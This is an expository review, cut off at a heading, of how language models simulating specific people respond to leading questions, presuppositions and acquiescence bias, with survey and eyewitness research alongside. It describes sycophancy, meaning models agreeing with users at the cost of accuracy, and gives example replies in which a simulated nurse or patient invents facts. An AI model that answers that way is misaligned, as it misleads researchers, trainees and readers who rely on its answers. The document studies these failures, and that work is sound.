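# Leading questions and acquiescent answers in language models simulating specific people

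## What a leading question asks of a simulated person

A simulated person is a language model that answers in the first person as one particular individual, real or invented. Market researchers use simulated people in place of survey respondents, counselling and medical trainers use them as practice patients, and companies offer conversations with simulated public figures. Each simulation takes its facts from a record, which may be a profile, interview transcript, set of survey answers or biography. If the record comes from a living individual whose own answers can be compared with the model's, researchers usually call the simulation a digital twin.

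No record covers everything a user might ask about, and users put their own claims into their questions. In a hypothetical example, a profile records that a retired nurse left her job in 2019, but not why. A user asks the simulated nurse, "How did the burnout that made you quit affect your family?" The profile supports only the claim that she left. It doesn't show that she had burnout, that burnout made her quit, or that she has a family.

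The model could elaborate: "It was hard on my husband. I came home with nothing left." That reply is fluent and sympathetic, but it invents a husband. The model could also deny the burnout: "I was never burnt out, I'd simply had enough of night shifts." This looks like resistance to the question, but it is just as unsupported, since the profile mentions neither burnout nor night shifts. Or the model could abstain: "I did leave in 2019, but I haven't said why." Only the abstention stays within what is known about her. Even an abstention needs careful wording, because "I don't remember why I left" would invent a memory problem.

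### How developers make a simulated person

Developers usually put the record into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers, and add an instruction to imitate the individual. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the prompt included the transcript, either alone or with the person's survey answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, gave each digital twin its human counterpart's answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. They note that developers can also retrieve the relevant parts of a record or train the model further on it. The characters in *Generative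 Agents* (2023), who live in a small simulated town, use stored memories to answer an interviewer's questions.

When a question goes beyond the record, the model's answer depends partly on its instructions, which differ widely between designs. In *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of AI doctors, the simulated patient is told to improvise when the available information does not match the doctor's request. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, the simulated patient is told to express uncertainty or report that the symptom is absent. *AI YOU Town* (2026) forbids the model to claim experiences beyond an approved summary and approved memories. The twin prompt in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) defines the person's identity by the supplied text alone and calls for "NA" when the text is too thin to support an answer, although it also restricts the model to a five-point agreement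 scale that does not include NA. Under the *ClinDEF* instruction, the model playing the nurse may well invent a burnout. If the only instruction is to stay in character, the designer has left the model to decide how to fill the gap.

The model itself tends to give answers that fit what has already been said. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a dialogue system to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. The prompt provides a brief character sketch, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. In the paper's example, a person playing twenty questions fairly picks an object and sticks to it, while a language model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The nurse's reason for leaving is likewise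 not fixed in advance, so once "the burnout that made you quit" is part of the conversation, a plausible continuation is one in which she burnt out.

Developers also train commercial models to be helpful. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that this training can make a model a worse simulator, because a good assistant is more positive and subservient than people typically are. If a user asks about burnout and seems to want to hear about it, a model trained to be helpful may describe burnout for that reason.

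### Who relies on the answers

Who is harmed depends on who uses the answers. With survey twins, the harm falls first on whoever commissioned the survey, and then on the customers or citizens the twins stood in for. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, warn that decisions about products and policies may come to rest on "answers that no one gave". Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, give an example from a study of home windows. One participant, aged 72, cared little whether a window would last another thirty years and wanted fewer draughts now. The twin put the thirty-year durability claim first, saying that "at this stage in my life" it wanted things that last. No leading question prompted this answer. The participant's record mentioned rotted frames, and the model inferred a plausible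 but wrong preference from them.

A simulated patient that confirms every hunch can mislead a trainee, who gets no warning that the question supplied the answer. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites a randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors in which simulated practice improved measured skill, so the habits a simulation rewards are likely to carry over. Invented answers can also distort tests of AI doctors that use simulated patients. In one case in *MedDialBench* (2026), the true illness was neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to medication, but the script made the patient fabricate symptoms. The patient volunteered a pounding headache and a sore neck, and four of the five AI doctors diagnosed meningitis. Because the fabrication was scripted, the case doesn't show how often simulated patients invent symptoms under leading questions, but it does show that a few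 invented symptoms can be enough to cause a misdiagnosis.

Simulated witnesses are used mainly to train interviewers, and the person at risk is the real child or adult whom the trainee questions next. With historical and public figures, the person at risk is a reader or pupil who mistakes an invented remark for biography. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned ten Character.ai versions of real public figures and 63 ordinary people. They checked claims about outside facts, such as institutions and places, but not the figures' own life stories. The Character.ai figures made checkable claims in 66% of their turns, compared with 51% for the real people, and about 21% of their confirmed claims proved false, compared with 5% for the real people. A character from a novel is judged against the book, and the person misled is a student who quotes a motive that the author never wrote.

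### Leading, presupposing, acquiescing, pleasing

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate four terms. Each names a different thing, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

A leading question is one whose wording suggests the answer the questioner expects or introduces something the interviewee has not said. This definition follows *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023), the official guidance for interviewing witnesses in England and Wales, which covers questions that imply the answer and questions that assume facts likely to be in dispute. The guidance adds that whether a question leads depends on what the witness has already said. If the nurse had brought up burnout herself, asking about it would be an ordinary follow-up. American law is looser. The federal rule on leading questions does not define them, and most courts borrow the dictionary idea of a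 question that suggests its answer, according to *Is a closed-ended question inherently a leading question*, a page from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). On either account, a yes/no question need not lead. "Were you tired in your last year at work?" permits either answer, but "You were burnt out by then, weren't you?" pushes towards yes, and the British guidance ranks such tag questions among the most suggestive.

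A presupposition is something the questioner takes for granted in asking. "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that the other person smoked. Even the choice of article can introduce a presupposition. The same guidance notes that witnesses make more errors when an interviewer refers to an object with "the" instead of "a", because "the" implies that the object existed. Presuppositions are often harmless. For example, "What did you do after you left in 2019?" correctly presupposes that the nurse left.

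Acquiescence is a tendency to say "yes" or "agree" whatever the statement. A simulated nurse who agrees that her work was rewarding, and a minute later agrees that it was unrewarding, is acquiescing, though neither statement was leading. The burnout question is leading, but it begins with "how", so it can't be answered "yes". A model with no measurable bias toward "yes" could still accept everything the question assumes.

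Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether to go to the restaurant instead of the film, ending with "right?", and gets a different answer when the two are swapped. This is a leading question, but sycophancy can also occur without one. A user might remark that nurses retire far too early these days and then ask the simulated nurse an open question about what she thinks. If she agrees because the user holds that view, the cause is the user's opinion, not the question's wording. A model can also accept a premise without trying to please the user. The improviser in Shanahan's account would accept the burnout premise simply because it makes a coherent next line.

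### Supported, contradicted and unspecified facts

Judging a reply requires checking each claim in it against the person's record. For simulated mental health patients, *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a profile supports, including explicit negatives such as "no previous treatment", from what it leaves unspecified, and does not treat missing information as evidence of absence. For simulated people in general, the record can therefore support a claim, contradict it, or leave it unspecified.

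| Status of the claim | Question to the simulated nurse | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Supported: the record bears it out | "Did you leave your job in 2019?" | Confirm: "Yes, in 2019." |
| Contradicted: the record rules it out | "Who was your manager in that job in 2021?" | Correct: "I had already left by then." |
| Unspecified: the record is silent | "How did the burnout that made you quit affect your family?" | Abstain, and keep what is true: "I left in 2019, but I haven't said why." |

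Zhang and colleagues also state the rule formally. Let *T* be the fixed set of facts in the profile, and let *C(r)* be every clinical claim that a reply *r* expresses or implies. The reply is acceptable only if *T* supports each claim in *C(r)*, at the scope and level of detail in which the reply makes it. Suppose the nurse answers, "Honestly, it didn't affect them much." This implies a burnout and a family, and *T* contains neither. A crude check for agreement might still pass the reply because it sounds like a denial. Claims that the simulated person made earlier in the conversation don't become part of *T*, so a simulation can talk consistently about a husband and still break the rule if the profile doesn't include one.

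Designers disagree about the third row of the table. *DIPSY* permits its patient to report absence when nothing in the profile matches the question. This can be defensible for an invented patient, because the designer may declare the profile complete, so that any unlisted symptom is one the patient does not have, but nobody can declare a real nurse's record complete. Kim and colleagues object to "I don't know" and score it as uncooperative, since a respondent who evades every question can never contradict itself and yields no data. That is a fair complaint about blanket evasion, but their scoring rule would also penalize the only warranted answer to the burnout question. Even their human participants gave substantive replies in just 86% of turns.

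### Faithful to the record, or like the person

So far, a good answer has been one whose claims the record supports. Most research on digital twins instead tests how closely the model's answers match the real person's answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations chose the same answer as the person they simulated on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When the people were asked again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their twins scored about 75% on a measure of closeness to the person's answer, but random answers scored 63%, and the correlation between twins and their humans averaged only about 0.2.

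Making a simulation more like a person can require answers that are not faithful to its record. A survey twin exists to predict opinions that its record does not contain, so a twin that abstained on every unspecified matter would be useless. Deng and colleagues instruct their twins to treat the data as evidence, "not a script", to infer the likely response, and to show small contradictions and biases. This is sensible for an opinion about window advertisements, but much less so for an event in someone's life. A real nurse knows why she left and would probably give a definite reason. A simulation that names a reason sounds more like her than one that faithfully abstains, but it is wrong about her life unless it happens to guess right.

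The conflict is sharpest where real people give in to leading questions. Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues (2023), in *AI avatar tells you what happened*, cite an experiment in which a clown visited a daycare centre. Afterwards 20% of the children wrongly said yes to a leading question about whether he had told them to keep a secret. The team built simulated children to train people who interview suspected abuse victims, and deliberately made them suggestible. These avatars run on rules rather than a language model. An avatar gives no response to a question about something outside its "memory", but if the interviewer repeats the question, it may answer "yes", with a probability set in advance from research on real children. In their first interviews, 42 professionals drew out an average of 5.2 incorrect details and only 1.2 relevant ones. An avatar that never gave in would have taught them that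 their questions were safe. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* also requires an avatar's responses to parallel those of children.

Human suggestibility does not make it acceptable for a simulated nurse to adopt the burnout suggested to her. Haginoya and colleagues fixed each avatar's memory beforehand, used evidence about children to set how often it gave in, and counted every false "yes" as an incorrect detail. The nurse's story about her exhausted evenings has no such safeguards. Anyone defending it as lifelike would need to know how often she, or at least people like her, would leave the question's premise unchallenged. They would still have to mark the burnout as false or unknown whenever they used the transcript.

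## Saying yes whatever the statement says

People agree too readily with statements, and survey researchers have been measuring this tendency for decades. In 1974 the General Social Survey, the American questionnaire on which Park and colleagues later tested their simulations, asked the same question in two forms. About half the respondents heard the statement "Most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women" and said whether they agreed. The rest chose whether men are better suited, women are, or the two are equally suited. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that 47.0% agreed with the statement, but only 33.1% picked "men" when they had to choose. By 1982 these figures had fallen to 37.7% and 24.4%, but the gap between them had hardly changed.

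Part of the gap in this experiment may arise because the three-way question mentions "equally suited", an answer that people who hear only the statement have to think of themselves. A cleaner test is to put a statement and its opposite to the same people. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews studies that did this with pairs such as enjoying and not enjoying socializing. If people answered by content alone, their two answers would be nearly opposite, with a correlation near −1. Across more than forty studies, the average was −0.22. In seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Carelessness would produce both kinds of contradiction, as would a reversal that isn't quite the opposite of the original, but unlike acquiescence, neither explains why agreeing with both is twice as common as disagreeing with both.

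Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%, and several methods give similar figures. In ten studies, for instance, 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Even when an experimenter asks no question and just tells people to guess which answer he has in mind, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

Acquiescence averages 10%, but some groups acquiesce more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. In the 1982 survey, 54.5% of people who had not finished twelve years of school agreed that men were better suited to politics, while 32.7% chose that answer in the three-way form. Among people with more than twelve years, the figures were 24.3% and 19.9%. Someone who saw only the agree/disagree results would greatly overestimate how much schooling affects this opinion. Schooling makes some difference, but much of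 the apparent effect comes from people with less schooling being more likely to acquiesce.

### Why people agree

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, since some people are agreeable in general and answer questionnaires the same way. Sociologists have pointed to status, since a respondent may defer to an interviewer who seems to outrank them. Krosnick attributes it to low effort, or "satisficing", meaning settling for an answer that is good enough. Most people first look for reasons to agree with a statement, and a tired or bored respondent stops before reaching the reasons to disagree. A respondent making no effort at all can say "agree" without thinking, because it is polite.

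The evidence favours low effort as an explanation for acquiescence. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when respondents are fatigued, among people with weaker cognitive skills, and on the telephone, where people presumably feel less accountable than in person. The evidence for deference is mixed, since some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower status and just as many did not. Acquiescence is weakly associated with being more sociable and cooperative. However, low effort doesn't explain why people who care little about a topic, and so should put less work into questions about it, acquiesce no more than anyone else.

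Krosnick reports that a person's tendency to acquiesce on one set of agree/disagree questions correlates at 0.34 with their tendency on another set. For yes/no questions the correlation is 0.16. So even with people, an interviewer who has measured a "yes" habit on an attitude scale can predict rather little about how they will answer when the questions change form.

None of these explanations applies neatly to a language model. A model doesn't get tired towards the end of a questionnaire, but training that rewards pleasing the user could plausibly produce something like deference. A model might also acquiesce because it learned from text written by people who do. Both would lead us to expect models to say "yes" too often, so the actual results are rather surprising.

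### Separating the trait from the bias

The standard defence against acquiescence is to mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of a trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier who answers by content agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who acquiesces agrees with both.

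Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into an equation. If *m* is the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's answer *x* to one item is

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait and *b* is the response bias, positive for a lean towards agreeing and negative for a lean towards disagreeing. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and *ε* is noise. Over many items the noise averages out. That leaves two means, *F* for the forward-keyed items and *R* for the reverse-keyed ones, both taken from the answers as given, before anyone flips the reversed items:

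*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The bias enters both lines with the same sign and the trait enters with opposite signs. Adding the lines therefore removes the trait, and subtracting them removes the bias:

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

Suppose a simulated person answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 4.2 on the worrying items and 3.4 on the calm ones. The two means average 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the person's answers are 0.8 too high on average. Half the difference between the means is 0.4, and adding that to the midpoint gives a trait score of 3.4, which is slightly anxious.

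A researcher who had used only the worrying items would have found a score of 4.2 and described someone very anxious. One who had used only the calm items would have reversed the 3.4 to get 2.6 and described someone a little calmer than the midpoint. The two scores come from the same set of answers but differ by 1.6 points, exactly twice the bias.

The model simplifies by adding the same amount of bias to every answer. This can't hold at the top of the scale, because someone who already answers 5 can't go any higher. The model also has no term for people who favor the midpoint or the extremes. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that omission, which becomes important when the respondents are simulated employees.

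The same equations provide a test of whether respondents in a group differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean, so the two means will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means will rise and fall together, so the correlation will be positive. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation. This share is 9% for a correlation of −0.82 and 84% for a correlation of +0.68.

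### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 language models, presenting each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with archived responses from 20,993 people. The inventory covers five traits and has roughly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Correlations between scores on the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. For neuroticism, they were −0.82 in people and +0.68 in the models. Bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

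Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items, as the equation would predict if their answers reflected only bias. Without those five, the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, so the result doesn't depend on them. It also doesn't come from models mishandling the word "not", which reverse-keyed items often contain, since dropping the negated items changed almost nothing.

The 81–90% figure is the proportion of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the proportion of any one model's answers. Even modest biases would produce a high figure if the models had similar personalities, and they roughly do, since their trait estimates cluster near the midpoint. The figure also does not capture any bias that all the models have in common.

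The size of *b* shows how biased an individual model is. Averaged over the personality and risk-taking instruments that contain both kinds of item, it was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for proprietary models, which here included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok tested in April and May 2026. The profile of the average human gives 0.09, but this slightly understates human bias because individual leanings cancel out in an average. Compared with the median individual on the personality inventory, the proprietary models were about as biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the downloadable models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, model size made little difference.

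Some models sit above the bias-free line and others below it, so as a group they don't show the lean towards agreement that sycophancy should produce. Meyer and colleagues also consider whether models have learned to give answers that make them look good. They argue that this would show up as trait and not as bias, because looking good means agreeing with "I keep my cool" and disagreeing with "I worry about things". They conclude that familiar effects of training don't readily explain the pattern.

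That seems right for the panel as a whole, but one model may still say "agree" too often because its developers trained it to please, while another leans toward "disagree" for an unrelated reason. Testing models before that training would help settle the matter, but Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through it.

Their results also undermine a common way of checking simulated personalities. Researchers often measure the consistency of a respondent's answers with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the items of a scale rise and fall together. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models reached alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments this consistency disappeared, and on one behavioural task alpha fell to −0.52. Across 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed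 items had a correlation of −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 in people.

Digital twins can look consistent too. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins and their human counterparts filled in a quantitative and an intuitive scale. Alpha was 0.78 for the twins and 0.79 for the humans on the quantitative scale, and 0.87 and 0.75 on the intuitive one. The twins also varied less from one another than the humans did. Alpha alone can't show whether the twins had captured something about their humans, because a uniform habit of answering could produce the same values.

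### Leaning towards "no"

Interviewers usually ask yes-or-no questions rather than using rating scales. Some researchers have found that language models are biased towards answering "no" to such questions, the opposite of the human bias.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks built from legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, with about 38,000 question variations in all. Some tasks need legal judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is void. Others are closer to ordinary reading, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Every text came with five phrasings of the question. For a contract clause they were, in essence:

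- Neutral: What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- Yes/no: Is this clause valid?
- Agreement: Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Negated agreement: Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Disagreement: Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, all five models rejected the statement more often in the yes/no form than in the neutral one, with increases ranging from 31% for Llama-3.3-70B to 203% for Mistral-Small-24B. An acquiescent respondent should do the opposite, because the yes/no form invites a "yes". "Do you agree" increased rejections by a similar amount, and "Don't you agree" increased them less. In German and Polish, the phrasing also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

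Answering "no" to the disagreement question means accepting the statement. Braun reports that "no" was again more frequent in four of the five models, and concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" itself, whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

This conclusion is less well supported than the rest. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the disagreement question with the number of statements the model rejected in the neutral form. But answering "no" to the disagreement question means accepting the statement, so the comparison should be with the number of statements the model accepted. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 2,915 of the 3,394 English statements in the neutral form. It answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,390 times, less than half as often as would be consistent with its neutral answers.

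One way to use Braun's counts doesn't depend on the neutral form. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. For each text, a model that answers according to content will say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so it should say "yes" half the time over the whole set.

| Model (English tasks) | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "yes" over both questions |
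|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o is almost exactly even. Yet all of them chose the statement's position less often when the neutral question became a yes/no question, possibly because of the order of the options. The neutral version always listed first the option that became "yes" in the yes/no version, so a model biased towards first options would have chosen it too often there, and any other phrasing would look like a move towards "no". Another possibility is that some models mishandle the word "disagree". Braun's data show very clearly that wording changes the answers, but not that language models generally lean towards "no".

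Other work suggests that language models share no general bias towards "yes" or "no". *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open-weight models on two sets of yes/no questions about world knowledge, partly to learn why humans might say "yes" too often. The cause could be social pressure, or people could merely be reproducing the mix of answers they have encountered, and testing language models offers a way to tell these explanations apart. The models were often biased, but by very different amounts and not in the human pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly biased towards "no".

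The earliest systematic attempt, by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reached a similar result with models that are now obsolete. They rewrote 176 opinion-poll questions to invite agreement. A question asking whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?" They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation and collected fifty answers to each question. Among the base versions of Llama 2, the smallest and the largest moved towards agreement and the middle one moved away from it. Typing errors, which people overlook, also shifted the models' answers. Braun objects to the wording with some justification, because a "yes" to "wouldn't you agree" can be ambiguous and the negative form affects people's answers as well.

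A bias towards either "yes" or "no" makes a simulated person's answers less reliable. A model that leans towards "yes" is likely to make the retired nurse confirm burnout that her record never mentions, while one that leans towards "no" is likely to make her deny it. A test that only counts how often she says "yes" would miss the second bias.

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* presents a method that removes the bias and makes the models more accurate, which is useful when a question has a known answer. The question about the nurse's burnout has no known answer. A perfectly balanced model would still have to answer it, and would have no better basis for saying "yes" half the time than a biased model has for always saying it.

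### When the model has someone to be

Apart from the digital twin experiment, the model studies described so far have another limitation, which is that they tested models without a persona. Meyer and colleagues gave each model in its default state the statement "I worry about things", and Braun asked about contracts. It is not obvious how a default model should respond to a statement about its own worries, or to the inventory's item about going to parties. Perhaps it answers out of habit because it has no information about itself to draw on. A model simulating a specific person has some information about that person, so the bias might be smaller.

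Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide the most direct test in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change in their organisation. For 100 of these employees, they wrote a profile that included details such as age, education, role and length of service, along with the employee's ratings of how much change was going on, but none of the employee's answers to the 68 items. They then had 37 models fill in the questionnaire as each of the 100 people.

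Two of the scales contain both forward- and reverse-keyed items. For these, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė computed a balanced acquiescence index, which, like Meyer and colleagues' half-sum, averages the forward and reverse items as answered so that the trait cancels. They then subtracted the human value and divided by the standard deviation across people.

The simulated employees acquiesced slightly more than the real ones, by 0.24 of a standard deviation on average. If the human scores follow a bell curve, that places the typical simulated employee at about the 59th percentile of real employees. Of the 37 models, 29 acquiesced more than the real employees, but the range was wide. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored +1.26, near the 90th percentile, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored −0.54, below most of the real employees. Because these scores are relative to people, zero would mean that a model acquiesces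 as much as the real employees did, not that it is unbiased.

This result and another of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's checks seem to conflict with what Meyer and colleagues found because the two teams compared different things. Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, treating each as a single respondent, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked at many simulated people produced by the same model. In the second check, they correlated forward- and reverse-keyed answers in 31 of the models, and every correlation was negative, as it is in people. The profiles give the simulated people different attitudes, which lowers the correlation. If a model also adds the same bias to all of its characters, every mean shifts equally and the correlation doesn't change. A negative correlation therefore shows that the characters differ in content but not that the model is free of bias, so the balanced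 index is needed as well.

The teams also presented their items differently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave their models the whole questionnaire at once, so each model could keep its answers consistent. That may have helped, although Meyer and colleagues found that a model's answers did not stay consistent on balanced instruments even when it was shown the preceding items.

The simulated employees' bias toward the middle of the scale was much stronger than their acquiescence, and Meyer and colleagues' equation leaves it out. The models used the endpoints less than people did and the midpoint more, even though the prompt had told them to use the full range. The answers of a single simulated employee had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for a real one. The models' average answer was also about half a point lower than the human average. Judged by the plain average,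 the models would therefore seem to agree less than people do, although most of them agreed slightly more by the balanced index.

Richer records apparently solve only part of the problem. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from people's earlier survey responses and tested them on two personality inventories. Twins given fuller and more relevant information predicted their humans' answers better than twins given only demographic details. But no set of twins passed a test of whether each item reflects its trait as strongly in twins as in people, and more than half of the items differed. The items that departed most from their expected trait were often reverse-keyed ones about openness. Response bias would produce this pattern, but reverse-keyed items also cause problems in human data, and one of the two human samples didn't separate cleanly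 into five traits either.

Acquiescence is probably a minor part of the problem with the simulated nurse, at least if she runs on one of the better models. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation on a questionnaire is small. It might move her from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on whether her work was rewarding, and over a few hundred simulated nurses that would distort a survey. But it doesn't explain why she invented a husband when asked about her burnout, because that question didn't call for a "yes".

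## Accepting what the question takes for granted

Suppose a user asks the simulated nurse, "How did the burnout that made you quit affect your family?" The user is asking about an effect, and takes for granted that she burned out, that she quit because of it and that she has a family. Linguists call the words and constructions that introduce such assumptions "triggers", and English has many of them.

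| Trigger | Question to the simulated nurse | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the") | "Did the reprimand upset you?" | There was a reprimand |
| "Again" | "Did you ask for a transfer again?" | She had asked before |
| "Stop" | "Did you stop enjoying the work?" | She once enjoyed it |
| "Realise" | "Did you realise that the ward was unsafe?" | The ward was unsafe |
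| "Why" | "Why did you fall out with your manager?" | They fell out |
| "When" | "When did you burn out?" | She burnt out |

The burnout question contains several triggers. "The burnout" is a definite description, "that made you quit" presents it as the cause of quitting, "your family" is a possessive, and "how" takes for granted that there was an effect.

### Why "no" leaves the presupposition standing

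Negating a sentence normally denies what it claims but leaves its presuppositions in place. "She stopped smoking" and "she didn't stop smoking" both take it for granted that she smoked, as do "did she stop smoking?" and "perhaps she stopped smoking". *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) explains that linguists call this survival "projection" and use it to test whether a claim is presupposed.

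A speaker who says "she stopped smoking" asserts that she no longer smokes and takes for granted that she used to. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question affects only the first claim. A listener who wants to reject the second has to do so explicitly, as in "She didn't stop smoking, because she never smoked." Linguists still disagree about exactly how this works.

If nobody objects, the presupposition becomes part of the common ground, the facts that everyone in the conversation treats as shared. In principle, speakers should presuppose only what is already there, but they often presuppose something new and listeners add it without comment. Linguists call this accommodation. When a colleague says she has to take her dog to the vet, nobody asks her to establish first that she has a dog. Sieker and colleagues point out that listeners would react differently if she said she had to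 take her penguin, because accommodation depends heavily on plausibility.

Accommodation saves time, but it can also lead people to accept a false presupposition. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a man who asks how old the king of France is. If the listener replies "65", the man is left believing that they both think France has a king.

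### A quieter commitment than "yes"

We can think of a question as the set of answers it permits. "Did you burn out?" permits "yes" and "no", which cover every possibility, so the nurse can answer truthfully whatever happened. "When did you burn out?" permits "in 2017", "in 2018" and so on, all of which imply that she burnt out. If she never did, none of these answers is true, and she has to reject the question to reply truthfully.

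Her commitment is also harder to see when she answers "Around the spring of 2018" than when she answers "Yes, I was burnt out." Both answers commit her equally to having burnt out, but only the second mentions burnout, which makes the claim easier for a reader to check against the profile. Objecting also takes more effort, because "no" is an expected answer to a yes/no question, while "I never burnt out" interrupts the conversation the user was trying to have.

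Yes/no questions can also contain presuppositions, and a tendency to answer "no" doesn't protect a model from accepting them. If the user asks, "Did you tell your manager about the burnout?", a model that replies "No, I kept it to myself" has still accepted that the person it is simulating was burned out.

### Broken glass and a barn

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some of the students, the question used "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead. Average estimates ranged from just under 32 miles per hour for "contacted" to just over 40 for "smashed".

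In a second experiment, 150 students watched one film. Fifty answered the speed question with "smashed", fifty answered it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, the experimenters asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the rest. "Smashed" presupposes a violent collision, and some students apparently filled in the broken glass they would expect from one.

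In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. The film showed no barn. Loftus asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

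In another experiment in the same paper, presupposing an object led more students to falsely report seeing it than asking about it directly did, although most students resisted both kinds of question. Some students answered direct questions about things that weren't in the film, such as whether they had seen a barn. Others answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as whether they had seen a station wagon parked in front of the barn. A week later, about 29% of the students who had heard the presupposing questions reported seeing the objects, compared with 16% of those who had heard the direct ones and 8% of those who had heard neither.

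These experiments measured what people reported a week later, not whether they objected at the time. People sometimes accept a false premise even when they know the correct fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. But Sieker and colleagues note that no comprehensive study has examined how people reply to false presuppositions, so the model results that follow have no good human baseline.

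### False premises put to language models

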